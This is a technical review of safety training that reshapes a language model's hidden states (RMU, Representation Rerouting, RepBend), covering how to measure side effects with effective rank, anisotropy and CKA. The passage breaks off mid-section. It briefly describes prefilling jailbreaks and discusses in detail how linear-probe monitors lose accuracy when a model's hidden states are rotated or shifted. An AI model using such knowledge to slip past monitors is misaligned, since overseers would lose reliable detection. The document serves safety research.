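# How safety training that reshapes a language model's hidden states affects its abilities

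## Hidden states, safety training and the suspected side effects

Representation-level safety training is a family of methods for making large language models harder to misuse. In most safety training, developers show a model dangerous requests and adjust it until the text it writes declines them. Representation-level methods instead target the vectors of numbers that the model computes before producing text, adjusting the model until harmful material no longer produces the same vectors as before.

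Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced the best-known of these methods, Representation Rerouting (RR). They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The model's average compliance rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its scores on standard ability tests dropped by less than 1%. Such a small drop after a large change inside the model raises the suspicion that RR also did damage that the tests don't measure.

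### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It first looks up a vector for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole update in one line:

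$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^l$ and $f_i^l$ are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects the next token using these probabilities, and repeats the process. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a prompt of twenty tokens gives 640 hidden states, each a list of 4,096 numbers.

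The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. Information that an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. RR acts on layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3, so whatever it changes at layer 10 flows into every later layer.

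The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and dozens of layers write to the same stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream would not change the model's behaviour if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match. The position of a hidden state therefore has meaning only in relation to the weights that use it.

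### Concepts as directions

A hidden state is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The classic example comes from older models that gave each word one fixed vector. In those models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same direction connects male words to their female counterparts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to hidden states, describing each one as lying at some distance along thousands of directions at once, with the distance along each direction giving the strength of the corresponding feature. The hidden state for a question about forging banknotes might lie far along the directions for printing, money, questions and wrongdoing.

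It is still unclear how generally models represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other concepts, but also clear exceptions, such as the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim about directions has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. This matters for safety work because a "harmfulness direction" found in one model may not exist in another, or in the same model after more training.

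### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of examples. In its ordinary form each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and every training step shifts the model's weights (the numbers in its matrices) so that the target becomes more probable. Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix $W_0$ and training two thin matrices beside it, $A$ and $B$:

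$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

In this formula, $x$ is the input to the matrix and $h$ is its output. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For GPT-3, the trainable parameters can be as few as 0.01% of the total. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters of this kind learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, despite training far fewer parameters.

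RR and its successors also use LoRA adapters, which can cause side effects because the product $BA$ multiplies every input, harmful or harmless. In an adapter of rank 16, the size that several of these methods use, $A$ reduces $x$ to sixteen numbers, and $B$ turns them into a shift of the output. If all sixteen are close to zero for harmless inputs, the adapter does almost nothing to those inputs. Training can find such an $A$, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

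### Training on words and training on hidden states

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a large set of paired requests that differ in only a few words. In the harmful version of one pair, someone asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home". The harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money".

Refusal training handles this pair by training the model on example answers. The developer supplies a polite refusal for the banknotes and some advice on printers for the stage money, then adjusts the weights until those answers are probable. This also changes the hidden states, which produce the words, but the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) depends only on the words. A model can therefore learn to begin with "I can't help with that" while keeping nearly all the internal computation it would use to explain how to forge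 a note.

Zou and colleagues argue that this is what usually happens, and their results with prefilling attacks support them. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, complied with 12.4% of plain harmful requests and 84.9% under prefilling. Adding RR reduced compliance under prefilling to 3.3%.

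RR needs no target answer. It runs the same text through two copies of the model: a frozen original, which produces hidden states $h$, and a copy being trained, which produces $h'$. Training turns $h'$ away from $h$ on a harmful set, which might include text about forging banknotes, and keeps $h'$ close to $h$ on a retain set, which might include text about stage money. For models that already refuse, Zou and colleagues often removed the request from a harmful example and kept only the harmful answer, so that training would reach the hidden states behind the instructions in the answer. A model trained with RR tends to lapse into gibberish when an attacker gets it to start a harmful answer.

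A contrastive loss trains a model on pairs of examples, pulling the vectors of some pairs together and pushing those of other pairs apart. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that RR fits this description. RR pairs each text's hidden states before and after training, keeping the two close for harmless text and pushing them apart for harmful text.

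The stage-money request is a boundary prompt, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in words or topic. The retain loss protects it directly only if the retain set contains it. Otherwise, its protection depends on how well the training generalises from similar examples. For this reason, Zou and colleagues added XSTest, a collection that includes safe requests that sound dangerous, to their retain set, but no retain set can include every harmless request. Spillover occurs when training aimed at harmful inputs changes the model's hidden states or behaviour on harmless ones.

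### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, collects the hidden states $h$ at one layer, and fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for, say, harmful requests and low for the rest. The vector $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it a hidden state lies. An operator picks a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alarm. The simplest probe that Wu and Wei tested has 3,584 weights for a model of seven billion parameters.

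Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the hidden states to answer. Google DeepMind uses probes in its live Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted a monitor because current methods of training a model to reject such requests are not robust enough. Their best probes, which were more complex than linear ones, performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Anthropic combines linear probes with separate classifier models to defend against misuse. Wu and Wei call probes a standard tool for monitoring models in real time.

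A linear probe finds only information that lies along a direction, and researchers can miss even that if they probe for the wrong features. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence that the model stored the board non-linearly, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

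A probe can also become less accurate when the model it was trained on is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes on two open models, updated the models, and tested the old probes unchanged. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of the cases. Fresh probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the drop, so the information had mostly survived but its direction had changed. These were ordinary fine-tuning runs with training losses computed on text. There is at least as much reason to worry that old probes will degrade after training designed to change hidden states.

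### What the benchmarks score

Developers usually check for lost ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two that appear often in this literature are MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to chemistry, and in the usual set-up a model earns a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the other three. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems. The model writes out its working, but only the final number is scored.

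A model can answer an MMLU question with a single correct prediction, while a GSM8K answer requires it to stay coherent over many tokens. Simko and colleagues ran both benchmarks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after several kinds of safety training. RR changed neither score by more than 0.2 points. RepBend is a successor of RR that measures straight-line distance and draws harmful hidden states towards one another. Its damage looked mild on MMLU, where the score fell from 63.7% to 60.3%, but the GSM8K score fell from 75.4% to 49.1%.

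### The question

Representation-level safety training is meant to alter only the small region of hidden-state space that harmful content occupies. But all inputs pass through the same weights, and the residual stream has limited capacity, so the training may also affect harmless inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning offers a precedent for such side effects. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning, using a fixed dictionary of features learned from the original model. The overall geometry of the hidden states hardly changed, but the features did, and those for computer code were disturbed even when the training had nothing explicitly to do with programming.

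So the training may narrow or distort the space well outside its target, and this may weaken some of the model's abilities or make the probes that people use to monitor it less reliable, even if its main benchmark scores don't drop. Researchers could take three positions. The first is that the change stays confined to harmful content because the retain set keeps the rest of the space stable. The second is that the change does harm in areas the usual benchmarks barely test, such as boundary prompts, later training and the accuracy of existing probes. The third is that the geometry of hidden states is a poor guide to ability, since very different arrangements of the space can produce the same behaviour.

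## How collapse, anisotropy and rank are measured

Each of the three positions depends on a claim about the shape of hidden-state space. The claim that safety training "narrows" this space could mean that hidden states vary less, that they vary in fewer directions, or that they point in more similar directions. Each meaning needs a different measure. The measures are simple but easy to misread, and papers sometimes use the same name for two formulas.

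### The covariance matrix

A researcher first chooses $n$ inputs and runs them through the model, keeping one hidden state per input at a chosen layer. Stacked as rows, these vectors form a matrix $H$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is 4,096 for Llama-3-8B. Subtracting the average hidden state $\mu$ from every row gives the centred matrix $\bar H$, and from that comes the covariance matrix:

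$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\bar H^\top \bar H$$

The hidden states form a cloud of points. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the cloud's perpendicular axes, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one axis. A long, thin cloud has one large eigenvalue and many small ones, while a round cloud has equal eigenvalues.

A researcher comparing a model before and after training has to feed the same inputs to both versions. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) specifies a fixed set of 12,000 texts for every stage of training, so that a change in the eigenvalues can't come from a change in the texts.

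### Counting the directions in use

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction with any variance at all, however tiny. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smoother count. Applied to the covariance, it turns the eigenvalues into shares of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

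The effective rank is exactly $k$ if $k$ directions share the variance equally, and just above 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. Del Giudice (2020) explains this kind of measure as the number of perpendicular, equal-variance dimensions that would be equivalent to the real, uneven ones. Rotating the whole cloud of hidden states or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the effective rank.

The participation ratio is a second count with the same range, from 1 to $d$:

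$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Liu and colleagues recommend reporting both effective rank and the participation ratio, because effective rank is sensitive to the long tail of small eigenvalues, while the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues and so mostly reflects the largest ones.

A third measure describes how fast the eigenvalues shrink. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the language models it examines, the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$ the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is a hundredth, so a larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. Unlike effective rank, the exponent doesn't grow with the number of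 dimensions, so it is more convenient for comparing models of different widths. Using it assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law, and a fit that leaves out the first few eigenvalues will miss a change confined to them.

The name "RankMe" covers two different quantities. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to judge image models without labelled data, and computes the shares $p_i$ from the singular values of the data matrix. Li and colleagues compute them from the eigenvalues of the covariance. For centred data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, so using them makes the shares more even. For example, eigenvalues of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 3.60 by the covariance formula and 3.88 by the singular-value formula. Numbers from the two papers therefore aren't comparable. From here on, "effective rank" means the covariance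 version.

### One inflated direction

Suppose a model's hidden states vary along only four directions, with eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1. One possible change raises the top eigenvalue to 16 and leaves the others unchanged. Another keeps the top two the same and reduces the other two to nearly zero.

| Eigenvalues | Total variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 3.60 | 3.33 |
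| 16, 3, 2, 1 | 22 | 2.37 | 1.79 |
| 4, 3, 0.3, 0.05 | 7.35 | 2.37 | 2.15 |

Both changes give the same effective rank. In the second row no direction has lost any variance, and a probe that read the fourth direction before could still read it. In the third row that direction has lost 95% of its variance. The fall from 3.60 to 2.37 alone doesn't show whether the model lost detail or gained one large distinction.

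Representation-level safety training could easily produce the second row. It aims to separate harmful hidden states from harmless ones, which increases the variance along the axis between the two groups when a researcher pools them. The effective rank of the pool then falls even if nothing changed within either group. Researchers can avoid misreading this drop by reporting the eigenvalues, or at least the total variance, and computing the rank separately for harmful and harmless inputs.

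The choice of formula also affects how severe a drop in effective rank looks. Inflating the first eigenvalue cuts the covariance version of effective rank by 34%, but cuts the singular-value version by only 11%, from 3.88 to 3.46.

Variance is also a poor guide to how much a direction matters for a model's performance. Li and colleagues removed directions from the hidden states of several models and tested the models on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. Removing the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo-2-7B, an open model from AI2, lowered its accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten cut accuracy to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The information needed for the task lay mostly in the lower-variance directions, whose loss has little effect on the participation ratio. This is a good reason to prefer measures that use the whole spectrum and to examine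 its low-variance end closely.

### Anisotropy and the shifted mean

Hidden states are anisotropic when they crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. The usual measure is the mean cosine over all pairs of hidden states:

$$\text{mean cosine} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

An average cosine similarity near 1 means that nearly all the vectors point the same way. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) notes that transformers often give high cosine similarities even for unrelated texts, and that some conclusions about anisotropy depend on brittle measures.

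The four points (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) have a mean pairwise cosine of −0.33, because two of the six pairs point in opposite directions (cosine −1) and the other four are perpendicular (cosine 0). Adding (3,0) to every point gives (4,0), (2,0), (3,1) and (3,−1), and raises the mean cosine to 0.93. This shift doesn't change the distances between points or their covariance, and the effective rank is 2 in both cases.

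A rise in mean cosine after safety training could therefore mean only that training added a constant vector to every hidden state. This shift changes all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount, so a probe with a fixed threshold may start to produce false positives. But the shift doesn't reduce how many things the hidden states can distinguish, and refitting the probe's constant $b$ would correct the probe.

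Skipping the centring step can also distort the rank. The effective-rank formula then gives 1.22 for the shifted points instead of 2, because it treats the cloud's distance from the origin as variance. The RankMe formula of Garrido and colleagues has no centring step, so anyone applying it to language models has to decide whether to add one.

One fix for the cosine is to centre the vectors first, and Liu and colleagues recommend reporting both the centred and uncentred versions. But centred vectors add up to zero, so their dot products with one another largely cancel. If they all have the same length, their mean cosine is $-1/(n-1)$ whatever the shape of the cloud. This gives −0.33 for the four points above, and −0.0001 for 10,000 points even if they all lie on a single line.

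Averaging the squares of the centred cosines stops positive and negative values from cancelling. For many vectors of similar length, this average is close to one divided by the participation ratio, so both measure the same property of the covariance. Liu and colleagues use squared centred cosines in a penalty meant to keep hidden states diverse during training.

### Variation within and between classes

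The word "collapse" has two meanings in this literature. In dimensional collapse, the hidden states stop varying along some directions, and their effective rank falls. In class collapse, the hidden states for one class of inputs, such as harmful requests, cluster around their average. Class collapse can occur without dimensional collapse, because the hidden states for the full set of inputs can still vary along every direction.

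Class collapse calls for a measure that splits the variance in two. Let $\mu_c$ be the average hidden state of class $c$, which has $n_c$ members, and $\mu$ the average of all $n$ hidden states:

$$V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert h_i-\mu_c\rVert^2,\qquad V_{\text{between}}=\sum_c\frac{n_c}{n}\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2$$

Within-class and between-class variance add up to the total variance, and researchers report their ratio. Here the ratio is $V_{\text{within}}/V_{\text{between}}$, so a low value means tight, well-separated classes. Some papers, including that of Liu and colleagues, use the inverse.

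This ratio can mislead in the same way as the effective rank, because it can fall further when training only moves the classes apart than when it erases all the variation within one of them. Suppose there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless hidden states, each class has a variance of 8, and the between-class variance is 2, for a ratio of 4. If training squeezes the harmful class to its average, the average within-class variance drops to 4 and the ratio to 2. If training instead only doubles the distance between the two class averages, the between-class variance rises to 8 and the ratio falls to 1.

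For safety training, the most informative figure is within-class variance, measured separately for harmful and harmless inputs. RepBend draws harmful hidden states towards one another, so a drop in variance for the harmful class means only that the method worked as intended. A drop for the harmless class would mean that the effect had spilled over to inputs it was not meant to change.

### Comparing two models with CKA

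The measures so far describe one cloud at a time. Two models can have identical eigenvalues and still arrange the same inputs quite differently, so researchers also need to compare $h$ with $h'$ directly. They most often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks.

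*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things* (2020) gives a plain account of the calculation. For each model, build a table with one row and one column per input, and fill it with the dot products between centred hidden states. Each table records which inputs the model places near which others. Then write out each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the two lists. In matrix form this is

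$$\text{CKA}(H,H')=\frac{\lVert \bar H^\top \bar H'\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \bar H^\top \bar H\rVert_F\;\lVert \bar H'^\top \bar H'\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. This is the linear version, and other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity.

*POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget chosen material, proves that CKA stays at 1 if training rotates all the hidden states or scales them all by the same factor. Stretching the hidden states more in some directions than others does change CKA, but only slightly if the stretch is mild.

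Kornblith and colleagues show that a similarity measure unchanged by any invertible linear map fails when hidden states have more dimensions than there are inputs. Some such map can then turn almost any arrangement of the points into any other, so the measure would give almost every pair of models the same score. CKA avoids this by giving more weight to high-variance directions, but that weighting causes most of its problems.

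### Where CKA misleads

The three sets of eigenvalues in the table show that CKA can treat deleting half the directions as a smaller change than rescaling one of them. With the four axes held fixed, doubling every value along the first axis raises its variance from 4 in the first row to 16 in the second, and CKA between the two rows is 0.87. The next layer could undo this change completely by halving its weights on that axis. In the third row, two directions nearly vanish, but CKA with the first row is 0.93. Deleting those two directions entirely lowers it only to 0.91.

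Experiments on trained networks show both kinds of error. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes tests in which researchers removed some of the principal components, the axes of the cloud, from a network's representations. CKA stayed high even after the network's accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) found that they could often manipulate the CKA value easily without substantially changing what the models did. In one such case described in the survey, researchers altered several layers of a network until the CKA scores between them matched values chosen in advance, and the network's function hardly changed.

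Model stitching tests more directly whether two representations are interchangeable. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small connecting layer, then measures how well the combined network performs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that connections with high accuracy can have markedly lower CKA. It also points out that a connection with the best possible CKA can be useless, because rotating its output doesn't change CKA but makes the later layers fail, since they were trained on the original orientation.

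A frozen probe has a fixed direction $w$, so a rotation of $h'$ can make its readings wrong while CKA stays at 1. High CKA between a model and its safety-trained version therefore doesn't show that probes trained on the original model still work.

CKA still has some value. The same survey cites a study of language and image models in which CKA tracked differences in behaviour better than an older family of measures did, and Kornblith and colleagues found that it reliably matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting points. But there is no CKA value below which a model counts as damaged, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the numbers have no intuitive meaning. A CKA of 0.9 after safety training is informative only when compared with a baseline, such as the CKA after ordinary fine-tuning of the same length.

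### How many inputs, and which ones

The number of inputs limits the measured rank. After centring, $n$ hidden states can vary along at most $n-1$ directions, so 500 prompts can never give an effective rank above 499. The measured rank is still too low when $n$ exceeds the hidden dimension $d$. If hidden states varied equally in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, the participation ratio should be 4,096, but random sampling makes some directions look wider than others. The expected result is roughly $4096\,n/(4096+n)$, or about 446 with 500 inputs and 2,906 with 10,000. The error is smaller for real hidden states, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, but it still lowers the measured rank.

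Li and colleagues estimated that about 10,000 samples are needed, and used 15,000 text sequences. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images. Sets of harmful requests are often much smaller. If a researcher measures 500 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, the harmful class may look narrower only because it has fewer samples. Using equal numbers of each corrects the comparison but not the absolute values. Taking many tokens from each text helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring tokens have related hidden states.

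Using too few inputs inflates CKA. Two unrelated clouds of random noise in 4,096 dimensions have a CKA of about 0.89 with 500 points each, and 0.29 with 10,000. In so many dimensions, the points in each cloud are almost perpendicular to one another, so the two tables of dot products look alike even though the clouds are unrelated. A small evaluation set can therefore make a retrained model seem closer to the original than it is.

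The choice of layer also matters. Li and colleagues measured the last layer, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from it, and found that the broad trends during pretraining were similar at other depths. But safety training can target specific layers. RR, for example, computes its loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3, and by the last layer its direct effect has mixed with the resulting changes in later layers. A study of spillover therefore needs measurements at the targeted layers and at several after them.

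Token position can distort the results in a similar way. In a chat model, the last token of a prompt is often a formatting marker that is the same for every prompt. The hidden states at that position share the marker's contribution, which tends to raise their raw cosine similarity. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the prompt, the early and late parts of the response, and any refusal separately.

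They also warn that results depend on whether the model reads a fixed response or writes its own. This matters especially for RR, because a model that lapses into gibberish writes different text from the original model, so hidden states taken from its own output would reflect both the change in the model and the change in the text.

The choice of inputs may matter most. Hidden states can stay the same on encyclopedia articles while changing a lot on boundary prompts, such as the request about stage money. Computing CKA on harmful and harmless inputs together mixes the intended change with the spillover.

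Finally, a few very large coordinates can dominate these measures. When 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates each have variance 1, the participation ratio and effective rank are both 4,096. Raising one coordinate's variance to 4,095, as much as all the others together, lowers the participation ratio to 4 and the effective rank to 128, although the other coordinates vary as much as before. A large constant coordinate can similarly inflate the raw cosine. If one coordinate always equals 100 and the other 4,095 vary around zero with variance 1, two unrelated hidden states will have a cosine of about 0.71. Repeating the measurement without the largest coordinates, or after scaling each coordinate to equal variance, shows how much the result depended on them.

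### Three different ranks

Papers on fine-tuning also use "rank" for properties of the weights, which are not measurements of hidden states. Even the two weight-based quantities, ordinary rank and stable rank, can behave very differently. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) compared weights before and after training in 42 cases, covering ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Ordinary rank was unsuitable for this comparison. In one group of matrices it appeared to jump by as much as 1,439 because many tiny singular values had crossed the threshold of rounding error.

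The stable rank of an update doesn't simply add to that of the matrix it modifies. The original weight matrices had average stable ranks between about 109 and 184, and the updates (the new weights minus the old) ranged from 6.6 to 382. The stable rank of the weights never changed by more than about 3%. The update with a stable rank of 382 raised the weights' stable rank only from 178.5 to 184.3.

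Qi and colleagues didn't measure hidden states, and their result can't replace such a measurement. The rank of hidden states depends on the inputs as well as the weights. For example, the same model will use fewer directions on a thousand simple arithmetic problems than on a thousand varied web pages.

The rank of an update, the rank of the weight matrix it changes and the effective rank of that matrix's outputs can differ greatly. In a toy example, a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs blocks one direction and passes all the others through unchanged. The inputs vary equally along the 4,095 unblocked directions, and as much along the blocked direction as along all the others combined. The outputs therefore have an effective rank of 4,095. A rank-one update that unblocks the blocked direction raises the rank of the weight matrix from 4,095 to 4,096 but lowers the effective rank of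 the outputs to 128, because one direction now has half the variance.

The same caution applies to LoRA. A rank-16 adapter can shift its matrix's output along at most 16 directions. But safety training places adapters in many matrices, and later layers process the shifts non-linearly, so the difference between $h'$ and $h$ at layer 20 may span far more than 16. The adapter's low rank also doesn't limit how far the hidden states spread or shrink.

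## The view that the change stays confined to harmful content

The designers of these methods expect little spillover because every loss they use also penalises changes on harmless text. Whether that penalty is enough depends partly on how far the loss on harmful text requires the hidden states to move. One way to estimate this is to calculate which hidden states would bring the harmful-text part of the loss to zero, since that part stops changing the model once it reaches zero. The answer differs a great deal between RMU, RR, RepBend and the triplet loss.

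### RMU: a single point

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the oldest of the four. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

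$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h'_{\text{harm}}-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h'_{\text{ret}}-h_{\text{ret}}\rVert^2$$

The subscripts mark texts from the harmful set and the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over them. The vector $u$ is a random direction fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. The second term is the retain term, weighted by $\alpha$.

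The first term is zero only if every token of every harmful text has the hidden state $cu$ at the chosen layer. This is complete class collapse, with zero within-class variance. Later layers then receive the same vector whether the text was about viruses or malware, so they can't produce an answer specific to either topic. Dang and colleagues model the hidden state after successful training as $cu$ plus a small random error. They show that the next-token scores then vary randomly around values that depend only on $cu$, so the model loses confidence and writes wrong or meaningless text.

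In practice, training may not get this far. Dang and colleagues found that the loss fails to converge when the harmful hidden states are longer than $c$, which makes RMU less effective at middle and later layers. They address this by scaling each text's target to the original length of its hidden state, so the targets lie along one ray instead of at one point.

The class collapse comes from RMU's use of a single target point, which unlearning doesn't inherently need. In the first version of their paper, Li, Pan and colleagues used a method called CUT, in which the target for each harmful text was its original hidden state plus a shift. They computed the shift by comparing the hidden states for two short prompts, one telling the model it was a novice at a topic and the other telling it that it was an expert. Adding the same shift to every harmful hidden state would move them all without changing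 their covariance.

### RR: a right angle or more

Zou and colleagues built RR on RMU but gave up the fixed target, which needed extensive tuning. At step $t$ of $T$, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{harm}},h'_{\text{harm}})\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert h_{\text{ret}}-h'_{\text{ret}}\rVert$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For Llama-3, $\alpha$ is 10 and training lasts 150 steps, so the weight on the harmful term falls from about 10 to 5 while the weight on the retain term rises from about 0 to 5. Early training therefore moves harmful hidden states with almost no restraint, and later training has to repair any resulting damage to harmless ones. By the last step, shifting a harmless hidden state by a distance of 1 adds as much to the loss as leaving a harmful one's direction unchanged.

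The harmful term is zero whenever the angle between $h'$ and $h$ is at least 90 degrees. Half of the space meets this condition, so RR doesn't require collapse of either kind. Suppose training grouped the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3's hidden states into pairs and replaced each pair $(x,y)$ with $(-y,x)$. Every vector would then be at a right angle to the original. This is a rotation, so the eigenvalues would stay the same and CKA would be 1, but the later layers would no longer process the vectors correctly.

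The loss would be just as low if every harmful hidden state moved to the same point, as long as that point was at least a right angle away from each of the old positions. RR never compares one harmful text with another, so it doesn't favour moving their hidden states to one point over keeping them separate.

Training could also make the new hidden states nearly perpendicular to the old ones by adding the same long vector, perpendicular to all the old states, to each of them. If the vector is ten times as long as $h$, the cosine between $h$ and $h'$ drops to about 0.1. Attention and the feed-forward network each rescale their input to a standard length before using it, so they would receive the differences between harmful texts at about a tenth of their former size. Effective rank would not detect this, because adding the same vector to every state leaves the covariance unchanged.

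Zou and colleagues ran harmful text through Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without RR and measured the cosine between the two models' hidden states at each token. RR barely changed the direction of the hidden states at layer 5. From layer 10, the first layer that the loss targets, it changed their direction sharply while the model was still processing the prompt. The hidden states also often became much longer, although nothing in the loss controls their length. In one Llama-3 example, this growth was clear at layer 20 but slight at layer 10. In one Mistral-7B-Instruct example, the change came only after the model had begun to write, and the cosines fell only slightly while the hidden states in later layers became much longer.

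Adding a long vector would make hidden states longer, but other changes could too. The examples were all harmful texts, so they confirm that RR changed the hidden states it targeted but are no evidence that it left hidden states for harmless text unchanged.

Simko and colleagues argue that RR is a form of DrLIM, one of the first contrastive losses, published in 2006. For two vectors that should be far apart, DrLIM adds a penalty of $\max(0,\,m-d)$, where $d$ is their distance and $m$ is the margin beyond which the penalty is zero. Setting $d=1-\cos(h,h')$ and $m=1$ gives $\max(0,\cos(h,h'))$, which is RR's harmful term, so the margin corresponds to a right angle between the vectors. Other losses, including the triplet loss, have largely replaced DrLIM in contrastive learning, which is why Simko and colleagues tried a triplet loss.

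Zou and colleagues also tested alternatives to their cosine term. RMU's loss didn't converge on Llama-3. It converged on Mistral-7B and made the model more robust than RR did, but the model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation marked out of 10, against 7.5 with RR. Another variant, which used a new random target at every step, worked on Llama-3 when all the target's coordinates were positive and failed when they were centred on zero. A likely reason is that random positive vectors all lie within roughly 30 degrees of the same diagonal, so successive steps pull in similar directions, while steps towards centred vectors cancel out.

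### RepBend: no stopping point

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the cosine with straight-line distance and added two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\lVert h'_{\text{ret}}-h_{\text{ret}}\rVert-\alpha\,\lVert h'_{\text{harm}}-h_{\text{harm}}\rVert-\beta\,\overline{\cos}(A)+\gamma\,\text{KL}$$

The first term keeps harmless hidden states in place, and the second rewards distance from the original hidden states of harmful requests. In the third, $\overline{\cos}(A)$ is the average cosine between the new hidden states of harmful requests. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's on harmless text, and is zero when they are identical.

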